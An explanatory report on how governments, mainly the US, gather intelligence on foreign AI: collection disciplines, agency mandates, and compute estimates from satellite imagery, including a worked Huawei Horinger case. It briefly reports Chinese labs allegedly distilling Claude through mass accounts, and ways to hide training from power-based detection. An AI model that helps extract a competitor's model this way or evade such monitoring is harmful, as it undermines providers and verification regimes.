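# How states collect intelligence on foreign AI development

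## What states want to know about foreign AI and how they find out

Governments collect intelligence on foreign artificial intelligence (AI) to learn what systems other countries are building, what resources support them and how their owners intend to use them. This information helps governments decide how tightly to control chip exports, how fast to bring AI into the armed forces and how closely to guard laboratories at home. It also helps them judge whether a rival would keep to an agreement limiting AI. Most public information about this work concerns American efforts to assess China.

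### Why governments treat it as a security matter

American intelligence agencies publish an assessment of global threats each year. The latest, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), came out on 18 March. AI and quantum computing lead one of its three parts (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026). AI is far more prominent in it than in the previous two editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and worried about new chemical weapons and about surveillance by authoritarian governments. In 2026 they called it a "defining technology for the 21st century", wrote that it had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and judged that other powers' progress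 was challenging American economic competitiveness and security advantages. They pointed to China's talent, data, government funding and partnerships abroad.

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which drew on conversations with officials, added that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than the agencies expected. By October the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, was also leading the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reported his view that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical ability in AI.

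### Capability and intention

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the House intelligence committee that the agencies judged China to be "the most capable competitor in this field" and believed it wants to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030 (Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). This judgment combines a claim about capability (what a rival can do) with one about intention (what it plans to do), and the two need different evidence. In her opening statement to the Senate committee a day earlier, Gabbard had made only the claim about capability.

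Capability usually depends on things a country cannot quickly build or scrap, such as factories, power stations and trained engineers. Analysts tend to state intentions as likelihoods because leaders may be undecided, may mislead others or may change course. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quotes the 2025 assessment that China is "almost certainly" following a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

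A rival's goals for AI also matter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts American laboratories' reliance on enormous computing resources with a Chinese approach of releasing models openly and using them quickly across the economy. If that is right, a ranking of the two countries' best models measures something China cares about less than America does.

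Having strong AI models does not by itself give a country a strong military. The usual measure for comparing models is the capability lag, the time between one country's models reaching a level of performance and another's reaching it. The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security news site, gave estimates of roughly three to seven months for China, but noted that armed forces take years to absorb such technology. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official whom the site interviewed, argued that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest and has the operational data. A short lag on tests is weak evidence of how fast a country can deploy models or what operational data it has.

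### How a frontier model comes about, and what shows from outside

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached at the time. To make one, engineers gather a very large body of text, code and images and develop algorithms, the methods that determine how the model is built and how it learns. During training, computers run the data through the model in small batches and after each batch adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, and once it is in service, more chips run it for users. The computing capacity used to train and run models is called compute.

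David Feith, a former official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, gave Congress a similar list of inputs: talent, capital, energy, data and compute. His testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, was about protecting American technology, but the list works equally well for monitoring another country's.

Some inputs to AI development are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. Chips come from a small number of factories and pass through distributors and customs offices. Data centers need land, cooling equipment and a large electricity supply. A data set or a new algorithm may leave no trace unless its makers publish it or talk about it, since it can exist only as a file or an idea in somebody's head. People fall somewhere in between, because outsiders can see researchers publish papers, change employers and attend conferences, and can notice when they stop.

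### The collection disciplines

*What is Intelligence?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six basic ways of collecting intelligence, which practitioners call disciplines. Each can be applied to AI, though several of the published examples are proposals rather than known operations.

- Human intelligence comes from people. The public thinks of spies, but overt collectors such as military attachés do most of it. An insider can carry out what no satellite shows: in January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. As Feith recounts, Ding took over 2,000 pages of confidential material on AI and was setting up a company in China without his employer's knowledge.
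- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications or intrusion into networks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes it as a way to learn whether a state is running AI research that an agreement forbids.
- Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, whether a camera or a radar took them. Among the signs an agency might look for, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists newly built facilities on satellite images that nobody can explain.
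- Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places. An analyst might set satellite pictures of a building site beside procurement announcements to follow a growing computing cluster, a use that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes.
- Measurement and signature intelligence works from the physical marks that an activity leaves, such as heat, vibration or a pattern of electricity use.
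- Open-source intelligence uses what anyone may lawfully obtain. The research firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, mapped 207 AI data centers in China, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Electricity use is one example of a physical signature. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, when the operator did not try to hide training, the method distinguished at least 96% of training runs from the ordinary work of serving users, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step prevented detection for long stretches, and the method still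 caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. These results are promising, but they come from simulation and assume a meter that reads the site's power at least twice a second. An inspector with access might install such a meter, but a foreign agency working from a distance would first have to obtain the readings.

Money leaves a trail too, outside the six headings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests financial intelligence for spotting chip rentals and hiring.

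### From collection to warning

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes collection as one stage in a cycle. Officials first decide what they need to know, and agencies then collect raw intelligence. Specialists process it by decoding messages, translating broadcasts or preparing images. Analysts weigh the material together, judge what it means and look for gaps that call for new collection. Their finished product goes to decision-makers, whose questions start the cycle again.

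Intelligence agencies must also warn decision-makers of developments early and clearly enough for them to act. An agency can collect well and still fail to warn. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that this happened with the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models startled senior American officials in early 2025, although Chinese newspapers had been profiling the company since 2023. The analysts responsible for warning may take a year to recognize the importance of public information about AI.

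### Compute, chips, people and models

In practice, states watch four things, and an agency that relied on only one of them would make predictable mistakes.

A country's computing power indicates how large a model it could train. Analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given stock in peak 8-bit operations per second. They also estimate IT power, the electricity a data center's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of a facility with 10,000 H100e at about 10 megawatts. A utility would notice that load but could not tell from it alone that the customer was doing AI. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power just as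 steadily. Giant sites are easier to pick out because a major AI campus can draw 300 megawatts to a gigawatt or more, by Feith's figures. Finding a data center does not show whether its chips are training a new model, serving customers or standing idle.

Analysts study chips to estimate how fast a country's compute can grow. They use evidence such as trade records, factory output and teardowns, in which they take a chip or device apart to learn who made it, by what process and with what parts. For China, two important quantities are yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory packaged beside an AI processor. HBM is a bottleneck in Chinese production. Feith, who was arguing for tighter export controls, told Congress that the leading American chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He cited estimates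 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei's output of advanced AI computing capacity this year may come to only one or two percent of the American figure. Production is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese firms use, because they can also smuggle in foreign chips or rent time on them in other countries.

People offer the best chance of learning what a rival intends, and perhaps of finding a covert project, an AI effort whose existence or scale a state tries to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as sources of information on how capable a secret project is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests monitoring a rival's AI researchers for changes in behavior that point to secret work. But a researcher who stops publishing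 may have joined a company that does not allow it, and a human source may lie or know only part of a project.

Models are the most direct evidence of capability, since an analyst can put questions to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the capability of deployed systems as relatively easy to infer. This is easier still with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. In the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such testing. Outsiders cannot test a model that a laboratory has kept to itself. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have "limited visibility" into China's unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told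 Axios that it is "arrogant and foolish" to assume that America has the best systems. Neither man offered evidence that a hidden Chinese lead exists. Their point is that released models show only the minimum a rival can do, and analysts need other evidence to estimate the maximum.

If states ever signed an agreement on AI, they could also use the same satellites and sensors to check compliance without the other side's help. In arms control, a state's own systems used this way are called national technical means.

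### Why AI is an unusual target

During the Cold War, as Feith observes, much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories, military sites and classified programs. Today private companies hold much of it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Intelligence Innovation* (2024) says that industry and private institutions now have the advantage over governments in innovation. An intelligence service that watches only government ministries and weapons institutes will therefore miss what companies are developing. The people best able to interpret a foreign result also often work for companies at home, and according to The Cipher Brief's article, American intelligence experts must clear heavy bureaucratic hurdles before they may contact them.

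An unusual amount of AI work is also public. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* describes how American companies mostly keep their models closed and sell access, while Chinese companies let almost anyone copy and alter theirs. American analysts therefore have far more to examine than their counterparts in Beijing. Releasing models openly is a commercial choice, and a company or a government could reverse it.

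Copying weakens the link between a country's inputs and its results. A finished model is a set of files, and once its makers release them they are, in Axios' words, "impossible to recall". A laboratory can also gain some of a competitor's ability without the files through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with its Claude models. Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April, described distillation as a way for Chinese laboratories to improve performance when compute is short. A count of a country's chips therefore indicates what it could train unaided, but may understate what it can field.

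The pace of AI development makes all of this harder. With a lag of three to seven months, an annual assessment can be out of date by more than the lag it was meant to measure.

### What the public record leaves out

Intelligence agencies publish their judgments but withhold most of the evidence. Gabbard gave Congress the conclusion on China in one sentence, without describing its sources, and outsiders cannot tell whether it rests on spies and intercepted communications or on model tests that anyone can run. Much of the other public information comes from people with a stake in the answer. Feith wants stronger controls, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The literature also leans toward methods that researchers without a security clearance can repeat, such as buying satellite images or testing a downloaded model. It rarely covers spies and intercepts, regardless of how much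 states rely on them.

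## The agencies responsible and the orders they work under

The evidence behind American judgments on foreign AI is mostly secret, but many of the orders to collect it are public. Two presidential memorandums and a White House plan cover the subject. Since October 2024, their focus has shifted from watching for foreign spies in the American AI industry to studying foreign AI itself.

### The orders

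President Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the agencies' collection priorities. The review covered the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which turns those priorities into guidance for the agencies. The two offices were then to recommend changes that would help identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to related industries such as chip design. This was a counterintelligence task and did not require the agencies to learn how good China's own models were.

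MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security Bolstering AISI* described the memorandum as making collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", but in the public text's passage on priorities, Biden asked only for a review and recommendations. He also issued a classified annex, partly about countering adversaries' use of AI, which may have gone further. The 90 days ended on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office. The priorities are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what changed.

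The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, includes a recommendation to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies). It lists the intelligence community, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as participants.

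This time the instruction targeted the foreign projects themselves, but the plan set no deadline and named no lead agency, although it did name one for many of its other recommendations. The instruction appears in a chapter on adopting AI, beside a recommendation that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence regularly compare how much American, rival and adversary security establishments use AI tools.

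The White House science office led the drafting of America's AI Action Plan and oversees how agencies carry it out, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations. Most signs of progress on the plan's intelligence instruction would be classified.

On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the whole AI technology stack. His definition of the stack includes chips, servers, cloud services, data, models, the security measures around them and the applications built on top. The order also covers foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies that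 threaten American security or competitiveness.

This is the clearest public mandate so far. It is an order where the Action Plan had only a recommendation, and one official answers for it. It still has gaps:

- Trump set no deadline for the collection task, though he gave most of the memorandum's other tasks 90 or 120 days.
- Commerce is not among the departments he addressed, and the public text does not mention CAISI. The Action Plan had made CAISI a partner in the same work eleven months earlier.
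- Under NSM-25 the intelligence agencies had to report to the president every year on what they had done. The public part of NSPM-11 has no such duty for collection on foreign AI.

A classified annex, due by early September, may fill some of these gaps. Most of the memo's public text concerns the government's own use of AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, titled his assessment "Trump's National Security Memo on AI Is All About Trust" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations.

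### One question through the system

Suppose a Chinese laboratory announces a new model and the president's advisers want to know how capable it is. No agency has published an account of how it handled a real case, so the steps below are inferred from the agencies' published duties.

If the laboratory releases the model's weights, the government can download the model like anybody else. If it does not, or if the advisers want to know what the laboratory is keeping back, intelligence agencies have to collect the information. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits people who might know. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite pictures of the data centers where the laboratory might have trained the model. Open-source officers read the company's papers and the Chinese technical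 press. For an AI company, this reading may be the most productive of these efforts, and it is certainly the cheapest.

Biden's memorandum divided the testing of AI models among agencies, mainly with American developers in mind. CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, ran unclassified tests covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center was to build classified tests of offensive cyber skills. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden told it to complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model and to arrange the secure transfer of open-weight and proprietary models to its facilities.

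Some of this testing has to be secret because examiners need to know the right answers to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, and those answers are classified. American companies took part voluntarily. A Chinese company has little reason to volunteer, but examiners can test an open-weight model without the company's help.

The memorandum behind that division of labor is no longer in force, although agencies may well have kept the laboratories and test sets they built. CAISI's current role rests on the Action Plan, which calls for it to lead evaluations that include the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The plan also calls for CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a plan for computing facilities that should include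 an AI test range, and told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work.

An intelligence assessment has to go beyond a test report, which gives a model's scores under stated conditions, and estimate what the scores mean for American security, whether the laboratory has something better in reserve, and how sure the analysts are. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence office can each write their own. When the president needs a common view, the National Intelligence Council, which works for the Director of National Intelligence, drafts one and the agencies argue over the wording. An internal directive sets the analytic standards, which the Senate Intelligence Committee wants to write into law, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal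 Year 2027* (2026).

The assessment goes to the president, the National Security Council, the Pentagon, and the intelligence committees in Congress. The Commerce Department also needs it to decide whether to grant export licenses for advanced chips.

The Commerce Department is not part of the intelligence community, yet it makes some of the decisions that depend most on intelligence about foreign AI. It also houses CAISI, the government's main unclassified tester of AI models. CAISI can easily share its results with the intelligence agencies, but its staff need security clearances and a secure room to read what the CIA or the NSA has found. The Action Plan recommended that Commerce and intelligence officials work together, but only on enforcing chip export controls.

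### What Congress has added

Congress instructs the agencies through a yearly intelligence authorization act, which it often attaches to the larger defense act. The latest one in force is Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its best-documented AI provision, section 6601, requires the NSA to issue guidance on protecting AI from theft, sabotage and supply-chain tampering by foreign states, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that, in the defense part of the act, Congress placed the subtitle on AI inside the title on cyberspace.

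The bills for fiscal year 2027 have more on AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, has a whole title on it with eleven sections. Most of them regulate how American agencies use AI themselves, for instance in choosing targets for lethal strikes. A few bear on foreign AI:

- Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI center shares intelligence and threat information with American frontier developers.
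- Section 708 would have the intelligence community's research agency study what happens when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones.
- Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before Commerce grants a license.

Section 709 could matter most, because it would tie an intelligence judgment to a particular decision and require someone to read it. The timing is a weakness, because a 90-day-old assessment may be out of date. Section 606 would place an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside Commerce, which would help protect the department's secrets but would not by itself bring findings about foreign models to CAISI.

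The same bill would create a task force to give "indications and warning" of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. None of the eleven AI sections would create anything similar to warn of a sudden foreign advance in AI, even though the agencies rank AI among the leading issues in their threat assessment.

In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version, which its chairman, Rick Crawford, said had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". Much of the published detail again concerns adoption. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that the bill would give the intelligence community's chief AI officer a basis in law. Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, had designated such an officer, but it is unclear whether anyone does the job now. The Senate committee would assign that officer new reviews to carry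 out. A year earlier the House had also tried to reform how the agencies handle open-source intelligence, but negotiators dropped those provisions from the final act. Because so much of the evidence on foreign AI development is public, that was probably a bigger loss than any vacancy in the AI officer's post.

### Money and expertise

The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, and the government keeps almost all of the breakdown secret. One of the few public figures is the $568 million the Senate bill would authorize for the account that funds the Director of National Intelligence's office. The House committee would "significantly" increase spending on frontier models for intelligence and cyber work. Senator Warner's office (2026) said the Senate bill would provide more resources for recruiting intelligence officers and expanding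 collection against adversaries. Neither gave a public figure for AI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many people work on foreign AI, or whether the number has grown since the new orders.

There is better evidence that the government is short of expertise, because two administrations have admitted it. Biden referred in his memorandum to a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government". Trump, in his, told agencies to speed up purchasing to close "the capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An analyst judging a new Chinese model may therefore have had less practice with current AI than an ordinary subscriber. This is a serious handicap, because someone who last used a good model a year ago is likely to misjudge what counts as impressive.

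In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to start building an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government and to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit others. The Senate committee has proposed a fellowship that would send intelligence officers to technology companies and then return them to their agencies. These measures would bring the agencies closer to outside specialists, but they would not remove the bureaucratic hurdles to contacting those specialists, even though an analyst with an urgent question needs to be able to call an engineer the same day.

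Some of the Senate committee's other proposals go in the opposite direction. The committee would close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, abolish the post of chief data officer, and bar the director's office from using its main account to support analytic collaboration by nonprofits that take money from foreign governments outside the Five Eyes. The last restriction has an obvious security reason, but some of the research institutes that follow Chinese AI may accept such money, and the agencies could lose their help.

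### Allies

Trump's memorandum directs the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging allies and, where appropriate, sharing with them what the Director of National Intelligence's analysts find about foreign AI. The Senate bill would have the director work with the other Five Eyes countries to improve cooperation with partners in the Indo-Pacific. The Five Eyes members already agreed on a public judgment about AI when they issued a joint warning in June.

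Britain divides the work much as the United States does. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) runs agents abroad, GCHQ intercepts communications, and the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees on assessments for ministers. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science ministry and, like CAISI, is outside the intelligence agencies. The British agencies keep secret what they collect on Chinese AI, and even less is public about other allies.

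### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). The Force is a White House task force with no reported intelligence collectors of its own. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

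The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Force's charter covers AI risks and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. These are largely domestic matters, and the order to collect intelligence on foreign AI still comes from NSPM-11.

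Clayton's own position has changed more. As Director of National Intelligence he must tell the president whether China is catching up. As head of the Force he must also keep America ahead, and he has told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with both jobs has a motive to prefer assessments that support the policy he runs. He could favor those that overstate China's progress, to justify speed, or those that understate it, to show success. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened. The arrangement could even help with warning, since the person who receives the agencies' findings now takes part in making AI policy and can raise them himself.

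How well it works will depend heavily on the analysts under Clayton. He took office on 3 August 2026 after a career in corporate law, financial regulation and federal prosecution. He helped found his law firm's cybersecurity practice (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*) but has never worked in the technology industry. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 19 October 2026) quotes praise of him as "a problem-solver with good instincts", but he will need people who can run tests to find out whether a Chinese benchmark result is real.

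## Estimating computing capacity from satellite images, power and trade data

Outsiders can estimate another country's compute by finding its data centers and working out what each one holds, or by adding up the chips the country has made, bought, smuggled and rented. Private researchers have published both kinds of estimate for China, using satellite images, permits, company filings and trade records. An intelligence agency would start with the same sources. It can add sharper images and stolen documents, but it still has to rely on inference because the chips are indoors, where satellites cannot see them.

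### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI, runs a database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* is a detailed public account of the building-by-building approach, and its staff follow the same steps for each site.

The staff find most sites through text, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. They then use satellite images to narrow the search. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

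Data centers and warehouses can both be big, flat-roofed buildings, so analysts look for three features together to tell them apart. Cooling units, on the roof or around the building, look like rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side. A substation connects the site to the grid and, in the United States, looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it.

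Analysts date construction by comparing satellite images taken over months or years. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free, frequent images that are coarse but show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, and the operator has to remove it. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Three formulas then lead from cooling equipment to compute:

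- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, the server and IT overheads together come to 1.74. The last number in the calculation is the H100's 8-bit speed. The staff multiply IT power by 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for others, to get the power draw of the whole site.

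If analysts know how many chips a site has, they can work backward from that count to estimate the site's power. They trust this estimate more, but they can seldom get the count. They usually do not know the type of chip either, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW would usually have between about 70 and 140 MW. The evidence for this margin is fairly weak. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values available for comparison, but staff had tuned the model on the same data. Based on product specifications alone, the error could be as large as a factor of two in either direction.

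In one of their checks, they counted seven cooling towers beside a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which by standard conversions comes to about 212 MW. The model estimated the towers' capacity very accurately, but that capacity is a poor measure of computing load. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's database entry for the site, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each of the three finished buildings, so an analyst who treated the towers' full capacity as computing load would have greatly overestimated it.

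Misidentifying the equipment can cause even larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the staff applied their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. An error that only doubled a plausible figure might have gone unnoticed.

The best protection against error in these estimates is a second source. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including direct reports and its own models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI's staff settled on 147 MW.

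### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site's history image by image.

| Date | What the images showed | Running IT power | Running H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones | 0 | 0 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 still short of several cooling towers; Buildings 2 and 5 under construction | 0 | 0 |
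| 11 June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Vapor above Building 1's towers; none at Building 4, which still has a crane over it | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 18 Aug 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5; Building 6 under construction | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Colored smears over the cooling fans in satellite images were the main sign that a building had started operating. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. The staff left the northern zone out of the count because it lacks the cooling that AI work would need.

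The 170 MW is the sum of 42 MW for Building 1, 45 MW for Building 4 and 83 MW for Building 5. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, lists the chips as about 104,700 Huawei Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs. Together they could perform 1.60 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives 81,000 H100e.

Satellite images supplied the information on buildings, dates and cooling equipment, while much of the rest came from company disclosures, chip availability and assumptions. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's racks were as full as those in the surrounding development zone, the Horinger New Area, where a report put occupancy at about 76%, and scaled down the buildings' capacity by that rate. Huawei may fill its racks faster or slower than the zone as a whole. With every rack full, the buildings would hold nearly 107,000 H100e.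 Turning fans don't show whether the halls are full, because an operator has to run the cooling either way.

The type of chip makes an even bigger difference. On 6 November 2026 the staff revised Horinger down from 184 MW and 89,000 H100e, a change well within the stated error. The same day they cut their compute estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although their power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. They had previously listed only the 910C there, but now judged that the site held a mixture of four chips, which satellite images could not have shown. The mixture included 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a model with little arithmetic power that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

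The power needed per H100e varies widely between sites. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. Google's Omaha site, with 237 MW and 199,000 H100e, needs 1.2, and Stargate Abilene needs 0.8, based on the figures in the November log. An analyst who applied Google's ratio to Horinger would credit Huawei with 143,000 H100e instead of 81,000. Part of the gap is due to the age of the chips. Omaha's first two buildings needed 1.8 kilowatts per H100e, only slightly less than Horinger, and the third, which opened around mid-2026, brought the average down.

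The database also projects Horinger's growth, on weaker evidence. It counts Building 2 from December 2026 because the local government announced a completion filing for it in September, and the staff allowed three months for installing servers. They expect Building 6 in February 2028, based on how long similar buildings took, and assume that 76% of its reported space for 100,000 chips will hold Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The campus would then have 351 MW and 141,000 H100e, which is double today's power but only three quarters more compute. *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's summary of its research, puts the campus today at 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

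### The dispute over satellite images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, responds to this argument. It concedes that cameras cannot see through roofs, but argues that images can be used to check companies' claims about construction and to make broad estimates of capacity.

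In October 2024, the builder Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it clearly could not meet its original date, and it had meanwhile moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

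The other case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a new substation. Later images showed a third substation of roughly the same size, from which the author inferred another 150 MW, and the utility's announcement confirmed it. Counting the cooling equipment gave a much less precise estimate of 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

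These cases support a narrower claim than the one in dispute. Ajman shows that images can reveal an exaggerated construction schedule. At Colossus, the inference worked because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation next to it. Neither case tests whether an analyst could estimate power accurately at a site with no published data, and neither provides much evidence about chips. The study's author also contributed to Epoch AI's database, which the study treats as evidence that the approach works.

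Heim and Pilz look right about chip types, given what happened at Wuhu. They now look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with outdoor cooling equipment. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 200 MW campus from a 1,000 MW one, which is often what policymakers need to know. But it is too rough to show whether a country has exceeded a limit by a tenth.

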